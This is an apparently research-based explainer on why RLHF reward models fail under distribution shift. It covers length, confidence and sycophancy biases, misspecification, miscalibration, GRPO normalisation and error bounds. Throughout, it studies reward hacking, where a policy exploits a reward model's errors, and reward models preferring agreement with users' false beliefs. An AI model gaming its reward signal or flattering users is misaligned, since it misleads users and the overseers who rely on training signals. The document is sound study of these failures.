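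Confident wording is another shortcut. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. They also tested for agreement with the user by adding a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model had got right without it. The reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases. The oldest model had the highest rate, but a newer one reached 58 percent.

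Some of these preferences may accurately reflect what labellers like. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used questions in which the user states a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. They also prove that, if data are unlimited and the Bradley-Terry model describes the labellers correctly, agreeing responses score higher on average exactly when the labellers' log-odds of preferring agreement to correction, averaged over pairs of such responses, are positive.

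Agreeing responses don't necessarily score higher when labellers prefer them in most pairs, because log-odds grow quickly near certainty. Suppose labellers prefer the agreeing response 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds for agreement are then slightly negative, so the correcting responses score higher.

If labellers do favour agreement, the reward model has correctly learned their preferences, and more labels from the same people will show the same bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the prompt's writer also labels the responses, since that person may share the mistake. However, their experiments measured scores, not labels, so they do not establish how much of the gap in public reward models came from labellers.

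Written guidance for the labeller may not be enough either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to labels that a Gemma model produced using Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the constitution explicitly discourages it.

To remove a shortcut, developers need comparisons between responses that differ in the shortcut feature but not in quality, such as a padded and a concise version of the same answer, and labellers who judge them correctly. Developers can also correct the scores afterwards. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and hedging biases by deleting a single direction from the reward model's internal representation of each response. The method failed for agreement because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing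 other harm.

Correcting one shortcut can also leave the policy free to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a recent reward model, with and without a penalty on length. With the penalty, answers became shorter but also more confident, and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Without it, the policy's expressed confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The paper concludes that the pressure to raise the score had moved from length to confidence. Short answers also have less room for caveats, so the penalty may have caused some of the extra confidence directly.

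### Misspecification

Now suppose the reward model has only one number to learn, the points per 100 words, and must use it at every length. No value of this number matches true quality both below and above 300 words. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue that misspecification leaves an error that no amount of old data can remove.

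Let L_old(θ) be the reward model's average loss, with parameters θ, on pairs written by the old policy, and L_new(θ) its average loss on pairs written by the new one. The argument then has three steps:

1. As the number of old pairs grows without limit, training finds θ_old, the parameters that minimise L_old.
2. The next policy update needs scores for the new policy's outputs. The best parameters for those outputs are θ_new, which minimise L_new.
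3. No parameters can have a lower loss on the new outputs than θ_new, so

> L_new(θ_old) ≥ L_new(θ_new)

The inequality is true by definition, so it does not by itself prove that anything has gone wrong. The two sides are equal if the same parameters are best for both policies. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the reward model cannot represent the true human reward, in which case θ_old and θ_new generally differ. The number of old pairs does not appear in the inequality because step 1 made it unlimited.

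In the running example, the slope θ_old is 1 point per 100 words. If all the new policy's replies are longer than 300 words, θ_new is −1 point per 100 words. For two such replies that differ by 100 words, the average loss is 1.04 with θ_old and 0.58 with θ_new. Giving each reply an equal chance of being preferred gives a loss of 0.69, so the reward model that fitted the old pairs perfectly does worse than guessing on the new ones.

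Ackermann and colleagues conclude that RLHF may fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training. They illustrate this with a policy that chooses points in a square. The true reward is a bumpy surface, and the reward model is a neural network with only four hidden units. The reward model ranks points from the initial policy accurately, but its accuracy drops quickly as the policy changes, and the policy's true reward rises and then falls.

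Refitting the same small network to the same comparisons, with importance weighting to emphasise points that the current policy is likely to produce, made it more accurate near that policy. The old comparisons therefore already contained useful information about the new region. The first fit made little use of that information because it mainly reduced error where the initial policy put most of its points.

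Fitting the reward model to the current policy's outputs only partly solves the problem. If the new policy's replies are spread evenly between 50 and 550 words, the best single slope for reward against length is 0, and the reward model ranks them no better than chance. A full solution needs a reward model that can represent both the rise and the fall in reward as replies get longer.

If one setting of the reward model's parameters matches true preferences everywhere, that setting is best for every policy's outputs. Hidetoshi Shimodaira established this for simple models in 2000, and Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, extend the analysis to a broad family of flexible models. They find that the best fit still depends on the distribution of inputs if the model cannot represent the truth. More flexibility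 reduces the problem by bringing the model closer to the truth.

The old data must also cover the new outputs. The reward model with two numbers can represent true quality exactly, but if no old reply is longer than 300 words, wrong values of the second number fit the data as well as the right one. In principle, coverage is always complete, because a language model gives every possible reply some probability, however small. With unlimited data, a flexible enough reward model would learn that quality falls after 300 words.

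It is debatable whether real reward models are flexible enough. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) argues that large modern models are close to correctly specified because they can represent almost any function. But a reward model of any size still gives each response a single score. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce their choices.

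Even a correctly specified reward model has trouble with finite data. Ge and colleagues prove that, once the number of old examples n is large enough, ordinary fitting leaves an excess loss on new inputs of at most about

> Tr(I_new × I_old⁻¹) / n

up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. Here I_old and I_new are Fisher information matrices, which measure how much a typical old or new example reveals about each parameter. The trace, Tr, is large when the new inputs depend heavily on parameters about which the old ones reveal little. Ge and colleagues also prove that no other method using only the old data can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

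Suppose that one old pair in 10,000 includes a reply longer than 300 words, that every new pair does, and that such pairs are equally informative whichever policy wrote them. On average, a new pair then provides 10,000 times as much information about the second number in the two-number reward model as an old pair, so 100,000 old comparisons provide as much as 10 new ones. With only 10,000 old comparisons, there is a 37 percent chance that none includes a reply that long, in which case the labels again do not constrain the second number at all.

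## Why is the reward model confident when it is wrong?

In the example of replies whose quality depends on length, the reward model gives a probability of 0.996 that people will prefer the 800-word reply to the 250-word one. For two replies within its training range, the highest probability it can give is 0.88, because their scores differ by at most 2 points.

A reward model outputs a single score with no measure of its uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) points out that policy training therefore treats every score as equally reliable, even when the policy has started to produce text that the reward model cannot score accurately.

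### Two kinds of uncertainty

Converting scores to probabilities does not solve the problem, because a probability of 0.5 is ambiguous. It can mean that people would split evenly between two equally good replies, or that nearly everyone would choose the same reply but the reward model cannot tell which. The first case is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the labels and does not shrink with more data. The second is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce.

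Separating the two requires more than one reward model. Take several that fit the training pairs equally well, and let p be the probability that one of them gives to A beating B. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, uses a standard decomposition:

> total variance of the label = variance of p across models + average of p(1 − p)

When several reward models each estimate the probability p that one response is better than another, the variance of p across the models measures epistemic uncertainty, and the average of p(1 − p) measures aleatoric uncertainty. If two models both give 0.5, the epistemic uncertainty is 0 and the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.25. If one gives 0.05 and the other 0.95, the average probability is still 0.5, but the epistemic uncertainty is about 0.20 and the aleatoric uncertainty about 0.05. A single reward model gives only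 one value of p, so its measured epistemic uncertainty is always zero, however unfamiliar the text.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, encountered this ambiguity when they tried to reduce the number of labels needed. They trained a reward model for summaries on labels for the pairs where its probability was closest to 0.5. After 4,096 labels, it was no more accurate than a model trained on randomly chosen pairs. They suspect that many of the selected pairs contained summaries of nearly equal quality, whose labels are mostly noise.

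Gleave and Irving then measured epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement among an ensemble of reward models. To have correct answers to compare against, they trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and used its probabilities to generate labels for the ensemble. The ensemble's disagreement on a pair was only weakly related to its error, with a rank correlation of 0.25 for 3 members and at most 0.36 for 42. They attribute this to every member starting from the same pre-trained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that reward models disagree much more when their pre-training differs, which fits this explanation.

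### Why the loss favours extreme scores

The loss on a training pair keeps falling as the score of the chosen response rises above the score of the rejected one. The loss is 0.13 for a gap of 2 points, 0.007 for a gap of 5 and 0.00005 for a gap of 10. The gradient shrinks but never reaches zero, so each update that includes the pair pushes the two scores a little further apart, and only conflicting labels on similar pairs counteract this.

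Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show that when the labels for a pair of responses all agree, the loss is lowest when the preferred response scores infinitely far above the other. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and labellers compare the best one with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. The 1,000 labels determine the first gap fairly accurately. The single label favours the best response with probability 0.73, but with probability 0.27 it favours the third, and the loss is then lowest when the third response scores infinitely far above the best.

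That example gives each response its own adjustable score. A real reward model scores all responses with the same parameters, so labels on other pairs limit how much one label can change the scores. Developers also usually train for only one pass through the data, because the loss on held-out pairs can rise after that.

However, shared parameters can have the same problem when a feature predicts the label perfectly. In the earlier experiment with a sycophantic phrase, the best-fitting bonus was finite only because some rejected responses had the phrase too. If every chosen response had it and no rejected one did, no finite bonus would minimise the loss. When the bonus is the only parameter, training ten times as long by gradient descent adds about 2.3 points to it. The reward model's confidence then depends on when training stopped as well as on the evidence. Real data can contain such features,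 as the apologetic refusals in RewardBench 2 show.

The loss contains terms only for the training pairs, so it does not constrain scores on other responses. Some developers add a penalty to keep scores near zero. *RewardUQ* does this for its ensembles, but that penalty also covers only training responses. Outside the training data, the score depends entirely on the learned features. In the running example, the learned feature is length, so the score gap grows in proportion to the difference in length, and the probability moves closer to 1 as a reply gets further from the data.

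### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a large class of neural networks behaves like this. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The theorem concerns classifiers, which give each class a score and convert the scores to probabilities. The argument goes as follows:

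1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every class's score is a linear function of the input.
2. An input that moves away from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. From then on, each class's score changes at a constant rate. Unless the leading classes have identical rates, one pulls ahead without limit, and its probability approaches 1.

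When an input to a ReLU classifier is scaled up, the classifier's softmax confidence in one class approaches 100%. This happens in almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes' scores have the same slope in any region where the network is linear. The Bradley-Terry formula is a softmax over the scores of two responses, so a ReLU reward model with unbounded inputs could become equally overconfident.

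Not every network is confident far from its training data. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks give every class nearly the same probability there. The scores in these networks are sums of bumps centred on training points, and all the bumps fade to zero with distance.

The theorem does not apply directly to transformer reward models, because it needs inputs that can grow without limit, and text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Hein and colleagues note a similar restriction for images, whose pixel values have a maximum. Transformers also usually normalise the final features before the last layer turns them into a score. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) proves that this final normalisation limits the output. Normalisation inside the network does not guarantee a limit, because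 connections that skip over the normalised layers can still carry large values to the end.

The limit on scores can be very loose. With 4,096 features and a learned scaling factor of 1, the normalised feature vector has a length of at most 64. If the last layer's weight vector has length 1, scores can range from −64 to 64, while a gap of 10 between two responses' scores already gives a probability of 0.99995 that the higher-scoring one is preferred.

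Limiting the output also does not make it correct. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, fitted small networks to simple curves. Networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of those with a single normalisation layer quickly levelled off, whichever way the true curve went.

Naim and colleagues found the same levelling-off in transformers that had to infer a polynomial from examples in the prompt. For straight lines with coefficients between −1 and 1, as in training, the mean squared error was 0.000009. It rose to 0.62 when the range was three times as wide and to 27 when it was ten times as wide. A transformer trained without the final normalisation had no fixed limit, but its error still grew sharply. Neither study tested reward models, which may extrapolate differently.

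Suppose the score in the running example levels off at 4 points. This makes the original error smaller, but the reward model still predicts a probability of 0.82 that people will prefer the 800-word reply to the 250-word one, when the true figure is 0.011. It also creates a new error. A 1,000-word reply scores 4 too, so the reward model rates the two long replies as equal, although people would prefer the 800-word one 88 percent of the time.

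### Tests of calibration under distribution shift

LeVine and colleagues ran an early test of how a reward model's confidence changes as its inputs become less familiar. They took a public reward model from OpenAssistant, built on the DeBERTa language model, and a dataset of human comparisons between summaries. They then inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, in the prompts, the responses or both. A higher rate of changes meant a larger shift. Their measure of miscalibration was the expected calibration error, here written as a formula:

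> ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. If 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.9 but are right 70 percent of the time, and the other 40 are perfectly calibrated, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12.

When the responses changed slightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. When they changed a lot, confidence also fell, which closed the gap. Calibration was worst just outside the training distribution, but better far outside it than on the original text. Changes to the prompts had little effect on calibration. Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected, which suggests that the reward model scored the summaries partly without using the prompt.

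Good calibration is easy to achieve on heavily scrambled text. The reward model only has to give both summaries about the same score, because a probability near 0.5 is right when both are nonsense. The labels came from people who had read the original summaries, so some of the loss of accuracy may have occurred because the changes to the text destroyed whatever had made one summary better.

Random word swaps poorly approximate the shift that policy training causes, and LeVine and colleagues do not claim that swaps represent all shifts. Swaps make text incoherent, while a policy trained with a KL penalty usually stays fluent. Swaps also reveal the reward model's errors only by chance, because they change text in no particular direction. Policy training moves towards high scores, and therefore towards text that the reward model overrates.

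The same difference undermines the detector that LeVine and colleagues propose for unfamiliar text. The detector classifies text with low scores as unfamiliar, which works for scrambled words. But a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model writes text with high scores, so the detector would tend to classify that text as familiar.

Tests on a different dataset are more realistic. Gleave and Irving trained their reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and also tested them on summaries of news articles. They describe the models' probabilities as well calibrated overall. The shift was evidently mild, since their largest model agreed with the labellers on 64.8 percent of the Reddit pairs and 65.9 percent of the news pairs.

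*RewardUQ* trained reward models on about 62,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench, a separate benchmark. For Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the expected calibration error (ECE) stayed below 0.1 with every method of estimating uncertainty. The researchers had chosen settings that kept it below 0.05 on UltraFeedback's validation pairs. The smaller model's probabilities clustered around 0.5, but it was slightly overconfident on pairs where its probabilities were well away from 0.5.

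These results suggest that a new dataset does not always make a reward model wildly overconfident. They are weaker evidence about policy training, because the test responses were not selected for scoring highly on the reward model under test. A reward model can be well calibrated on average over a dataset and still overrate its highest-scoring responses, and policy training makes those responses more common. A direct test would measure calibration on the policy's outputs during RLHF.

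### Large wrong gaps and missing gaps

A reward model can fail on a new policy's outputs by putting a large gap between two responses in the wrong order, or by putting almost no gap between responses that differ in quality. Only the large wrong gap is overconfidence in the usual sense. But the two failures can do similar damage in GRPO, the algorithm that rates each response against others to the same prompt:

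> advantage = (score − group's mean score) / group's standard deviation

The advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers a response's probability. Pan and colleagues give an example in which the reward model scores a bad response far above a good one. The prompt asks for a brief and practical tip. Of the four responses, one is concise and useful and scores 8, while another is long and full of bold text and buzzwords and scores 20. The group's mean is 9, so the good response gets an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one +1.66, and training makes the good response less likely.

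The bad response lowers the good response's advantage by raising the group mean, which GRPO subtracts from every score. Pan and colleagues describe this as GRPO amplifying an unreliable score, but dividing by the standard deviation actually limits the bad response's influence, reducing its 11-point lead over the mean to 1.66. No response in a group of four can have an advantage above √3, or about 1.73, so even a score of 200 would have raised the bad response's advantage only slightly.

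The division is much more harmful when the gaps are missing. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, found that the differences between a reward model's scores shrank as policy training went on. Sometimes that is correct, because training also makes a policy's responses more alike. But GRPO rescales whatever differences remain, as in this example with eight responses to each of two prompts:

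| Response | Score, prompt A | Score, prompt B | Advantage (same for both prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.01 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.03 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.98 | −1.07 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.99 | −0.53 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.02 | 1.07 |
| 7 | −1 | 1.97 | −1.60 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |

The reward model gives the best response a 0.998 probability of beating the worst for prompt A, but only 0.515, close to chance, for prompt B. The advantages are identical, so both prompts have equal weight in the policy update.

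*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains the effect by treating each score as true quality plus noise. The variance of a group's scores is then roughly the sum of the variances of true quality and noise. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every prompt the same total variance, regardless of how much of it is noise. If the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 0.015, it accounts for 64 percent of the variance for prompt B and less than 0.01 percent for prompt A.

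*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related lower limit on the error in GRPO's estimate of the best update direction. For a given amount of reward noise, the limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the scores. Other things being equal, it is 10,000 times higher for prompt B than for prompt A.

A small consistent bias adds up over many updates, whereas purely random noise would mostly cancel out and only make training less efficient. Suppose four of eight responses are lists, and the reward model scores lists 0.01 points higher but otherwise rates all eight the same. The lists get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as if the bonus were 10 points.

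The KL penalty then offers much less protection. With β at 0.1, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of a list by about 1.1 for a bonus of 0.01. After the division, lists score 2 points more than other responses, and the same formula multiplies their odds by almost 500 million.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports this problem in training image generators and calls it "illusory advantage". Reward models often give nearly the same score to similar images from one prompt. Normalising the scores means dividing by their small spread, which magnifies trivial differences. The generator then over-optimises for these differences and exploits the reward model's flaws.

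Li and colleagues tested the effect in language models by removing the division. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a Bradley-Terry reward model, with eight responses per prompt. Removing the division raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 48.7 to 52.6 percent, and its win rate on the creative-writing part of another benchmark, ArenaHard, from 61.1 to 68.1 percent. The division made little difference on mathematics problems, where the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct.

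The noise explanation predicts this pattern, but the comparison does not isolate noise. Removing the division also changes the size of each update, gives more weight to prompts with widely spread scores, and removes the limit on large wrong gaps. In the example from Pan and colleagues, the wordy response's advantage would rise from 1.66 to 11.

### When better calibration changes nothing

The policy trains on the score, not the probability, so better-calibrated probabilities help only if they change the scores in a way that affects training. A common correction divides every score by a constant, chosen so that the probabilities match the labels on held-out pairs. In the running example, dividing by 2 lowers the reward model's confidence in the 800-word reply from 0.996 to 0.94, but that reply still scores higher.

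Halving every reward model score would not change which response best-of-n selects, because the ranking would stay the same. In GRPO, the factor of one half cancels when the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages also stay the same. In the KL-penalised objective, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling β. The policy moves less far from the reference policy, so it loses some real gains along with the false ones.

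This kind of correction shrinks reward gaps by the same factor for familiar and unfamiliar responses. Steering the policy away from responses that the reward model cannot score reliably requires an estimate of epistemic uncertainty for each response and a training objective that uses it. For example, the objective can subtract a penalty when several reward models give conflicting scores.

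## What does low error on held-out data guarantee once the policy has moved?

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons, which come from the same source as the training pairs but aren't used to train it. This test measures the reward model's average error on the old policy's outputs. A new policy produces those outputs in different proportions, so the reward model's average error under the new policy can be much larger.

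### A bound on the new policy's error

For a single prompt, let e(y) be the reward model's error on response y, meaning its score minus its true value. The density ratio w(y) is how many times likelier the response is under the new policy than under the old one:

> w(y) = π_new(y) / π_old(y)

Write E_old and E_new for averages over the old and new policies' responses. The new policy's mean error then has this limit:

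> E_new[e] = E_old[w × e]
>
> ≤ √E_old[w²] × √E_old[e²]
>
> = √((1 + χ²) × mean squared error on the old policy's responses)

The first line reweights the old responses to match the new policy. The second uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is never more than the product of the two root-mean-squares. The third uses the definition of the chi-squared divergence:

> χ² = E_old[(w − 1)²] = E_old[w²] − 1

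The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows quickly when the new policy often produces responses that the old one rarely produced.

In the earlier example, 0.1 percent of the reference policy's responses had a flawed style with a score of 3 and a true value of −1. The error is 4 for that style and 0 for everything else, so the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is √(0.001 × 16), or only 0.126. The exponential tilt then gives these results:

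| β | Share of flawed style | 1 + χ² | Bound on mean error | Actual mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reference policy) | 0.1% | 1 | 0.126 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 2% | 1.35 | 0.147 | 0.079 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 83 | 1.154 | 1.151 |
| 0.4 | 64% | 415 | 2.577 | 2.576 |
| 0.3 | 96% | 915 | 3.826 | 3.826 |

With β at 0.3, the bound is 30 times the old root-mean-square error, and the error under the new policy almost reaches it. Cauchy-Schwarz becomes an equality when the density ratio is proportional to the error. Here the two are nearly proportional, since the ratio is 957 for the flawed style, where the error is 4, and 0.04 for everything else, where the error is 0. The policy moved to the flawed style because the error had raised that style's score.

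If the policy had instead moved to a harmless style that also started at 0.1 percent of responses and grew to 96 percent, the actual mean error would be about 0.0002. The divergence would be the same, and so would the bound, because the bound depends on how far the policy moved and not on which style it moved to.

Using w − 1 instead of w removes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt. The gain in mean score then exceeds the gain in mean true value by at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the error.

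Developers normally monitor the KL divergence, which gives a lower limit of e^KL on the factor 1 + χ². At 10 nats the factor is at least 22,000, which allows a mean error about 148 times the old root-mean-square error. The KL divergence gives no upper limit on the factor. If a policy gives 1 percent of its probability to a response whose reference probability was 10^−30, the KL divergence is only about 0.6 nats, but 1 + χ² is about 10^26.

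Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) call 1 + χ² a coverage coefficient in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They explain that guarantees for methods which simply maximise a learned reward usually depend on the largest coefficient among all the policies training might choose. The data must therefore cover even bad policies well, or the method may pick one of them.

A high correlation between score and true value on the old outputs gives no more protection than low error does. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as optimising a proxy that correlates with true reward under a base policy, and getting lower true reward than the base policy's. The earlier example with 10 percent good responses and 0.1 percent flawed ones fits this definition. The correlation over the reference policy's responses is 0.92, but optimising with β at 0.3 produces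 a policy much worse than the reference policy.

### Sampling, clipping and new prompts

Real training adds other errors to this one. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between the objective that developers measure on a sample of the policy's responses and the true objective, which uses true reward and the exact KL penalty. For a fixed policy, the bound has three terms:

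> difference ≤ sampling error + √(1 + χ²) × √(mean squared error) + clipping error

The proof assumes that scores and true rewards lie between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the reward model's training distribution gives nonzero probability to every prompt and response that can occur under the new policy, and that χ² and the average size of the policy's log density ratio are finite.

Only the sampling error shrinks as developers test more prompts and draw more responses to each. The middle term, which Tang and colleagues call the reward shift error, stays the same, and it becomes uninformative fairly soon as the policy moves. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the mean error cannot exceed 1, but with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 the upper limit exceeds 1 for any policy more than 4.6 nats from the old one.

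The clipping error arises because developers estimate the KL divergence from the log density ratios of sampled responses and often cap extreme ratios to reduce noise and stabilise training. In the example with β at 0.3, the flawed style has a log ratio of 6.9, and a cap of 5 would understate the KL penalty by about 0.53 points. Clipping weakens the penalty on responses that have become much more common, which are the ones the old data cover worst.

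Tang and colleagues also separate changes in prompts from changes in responses, by showing that √(1 + χ²) is at most a prompt factor times a policy factor. The prompt factor is the root-mean-square ratio of each prompt's frequency in use to its frequency in the labelled data. If long conversations make up half of users' prompts but a tenth of the labelled ones, and the mix is otherwise unchanged, this factor is 1.67. The policy factor is √(1 + χ²) for the prompt on which the policy has moved furthest. If the policy factor is 30, as in the example, the combined limit is 50 times the old root-mean-square error.

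Separating prompt shift from response shift helps with diagnosis, since developers would fix a prompt shift by labelling different prompts and a response shift by labelling newer responses. But the product can be far too pessimistic, because one unusual prompt determines the policy factor for every prompt.

### When low error implies low regret

A bound on scoring error does not directly say how good the resulting policy is. Regret measures that, by comparing the policy's true reward with the best and worst achievable:

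> regret = (best true reward − policy's true reward) / (best true reward − worst true reward)

In the two-style example, the best true value is 0 and the worst is −1, so the policy with β = 0.3 has a regret of 0.96.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* which training data guarantee low regret. They fix an error level ε and a regret limit L. They call a data distribution safe if, for every reward model with an average error of at most ε on it, a policy that is optimal under that model has regret below L. The average error is the mean absolute difference from the true reward, divided by the true reward's range.

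They show that data giving every possible output some probability are safe if ε is small enough. This also holds with regularisation towards a reference policy, when the limit L equals the reference policy's own regret. A reward model that is accurate enough then guarantees an improvement on the reference policy, unless that policy was already optimal for the regularised true objective.

The required accuracy is unattainable for language models. Fluri and colleagues prove that, without regularisation, the error ε must shrink in proportion to the probability of the rarest output, and that their formula is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^470 different strings of 100 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most about 10^−470.

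For a fixed ε, the data are unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and the data give its outputs a total probability below ε. The proof uses a reward model that is correct everywhere except on those outputs, which it scores above all others. In the two-style example without a KL penalty, a score of 0.01 for the flawed style is enough to make the optimal policy write only in that style. That policy has a regret of 1, although the reward model's average error is about 0.001.

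In some cases no dataset can be safe. If ε is 0.001 and there are more than 1,000 bad policies whose outputs do not overlap, then in any dataset the outputs of at least one of those policies must have a total probability below 0.001. Fluri and colleagues think this is realistic for chatbots, because a harmful answer can take so many forms. One of their examples replaces every space in the answer with a cat emoji.

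Under a KL penalty, the score that a rare bad response needs to dominate the policy grows only logarithmically with its rarity. With β at 0.3, a style that starts at 0.1 percent of responses needs a score of 3 to make up 96 percent of them. A style that starts at one in a billion needs a score of about 7.1 to reach the same share. The reward model's error on the rarer style is about twice as large, but that style is so rare in the old data that the root-mean-square error there falls from 0.126 to about 0.00026, even though the resulting policy is equally bad.

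Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this for standard RLHF, with error measured on the Bradley-Terry choice probabilities and a KL penalty in the objective. The reference policy's outputs are unsafe training data if every prompt has at least one low-reward response that is sufficiently unlikely under that policy. Fluri and colleagues expect real language models to meet this condition, since most possible responses to a prompt have a tiny probability.

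### Do trained networks behave like the worst case?

These are worst-case results, because a single bad reward model is enough to make a dataset unsafe, even if ordinary training would almost never produce that model. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this and note that deep learning often does better than its worst case. They suggest that their results may help explain jailbreaks, but leave open how many real failures arise this way.

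Training may also fail to reach the optimal policy in the theorems. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study simplified policies trained by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. A response's own contribution to the update is its advantage multiplied by its probability, so an overrated but very unlikely response has almost no effect at first. They prove that if a reward model is wrong only on such responses, the policy stays close, for a limited training time, to the one that true reward would have produced. This holds even if each update uses every possible response instead of a sample.

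If each kind of response had its own independent parameter, the time for an overrated kind to become dominant would be roughly inversely proportional to its starting probability. A kind that starts at one in a billion would take about a million times as long as one with the same score that starts at one in a thousand.

This protection is limited because the theorem from Shang and colleagues requires a starting probability below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time. A real network also uses the same parameters for all responses, so training on somewhat long replies makes very long ones more likely. A policy can then reach rare outputs in steps, as long as the score keeps rising.

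Lists and invented vital signs, the exploited errors described earlier, each appeared in more than 1 percent of responses before policy training. This suggests that the extremely rare outputs behind the theorems' worst-case results are not the main practical danger. The theorems show that a low average error on the old policy's outputs cannot rule out a bad result, but they cannot be used to predict how often RLHF will fail or which error a policy will find.

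### Benchmark accuracy and policy quality

Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of comparisons that a reward model ranks correctly. Accuracy guarantees even less than mean squared error does because it ignores the size of mistakes.

Accuracy predicts the results of mild optimisation. In tests of 113 reward models, *RewardBench 2* reports a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and performance when each model picked the best of 16 responses. For best-of-n, 1 + χ² is n²/(2n − 1), so at n = 16 the mean error on the selected responses is at most 2.9 times the root-mean-square error on the unselected responses.

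The link was weaker for PPO, which the researchers ran with 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. The comparison used the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which would hide any decline later in training.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found the same ordering in a controlled experiment in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then used each as the gold model for the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Expected calibration error barely correlated with policy quality (0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO). The experiment may make accuracy look more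 useful than it is, because random label flips add noise rather than the systematic shortcuts that policies exploit.

A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on which model wrote the test responses. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models, varying the share of training comparisons that used the initial policy's responses. The reward model trained without any of these comparisons ranked 76.2 percent of pairs correctly on other models' responses, but only 58.7 percent on the policy's own. The one trained entirely on the policy's responses scored 63.0 percent on other models' responses and 66.0 percent on the policy's own. A standard benchmark would therefore give the first a higher score, even though it is worse at judging this policy's responses. Reward models that were accurate only on other models' responses tended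 to produce poor policies and reward hacking.

But accuracy on the policy's own responses is not enough either. Razin and colleagues also built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave the responses very similar scores. Training with it raised true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. Across six reward models, the variance of scores on the initial policy's responses correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts, while accuracy on those responses correlated at −0.28. Six models is a very small sample, and the artificial one partly explains the negative correlation.

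More recent results are also discouraging. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against each of 13 reward models and found rank correlations below 0.4 between accuracy and the gain in true reward, some of them negative. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 for generative reward models, which write out a judgement instead of only giving a score. However, the accuracies of these generative models all lay between 73 and 76 percent, and a strong correlation is hard to find in such a narrow range.

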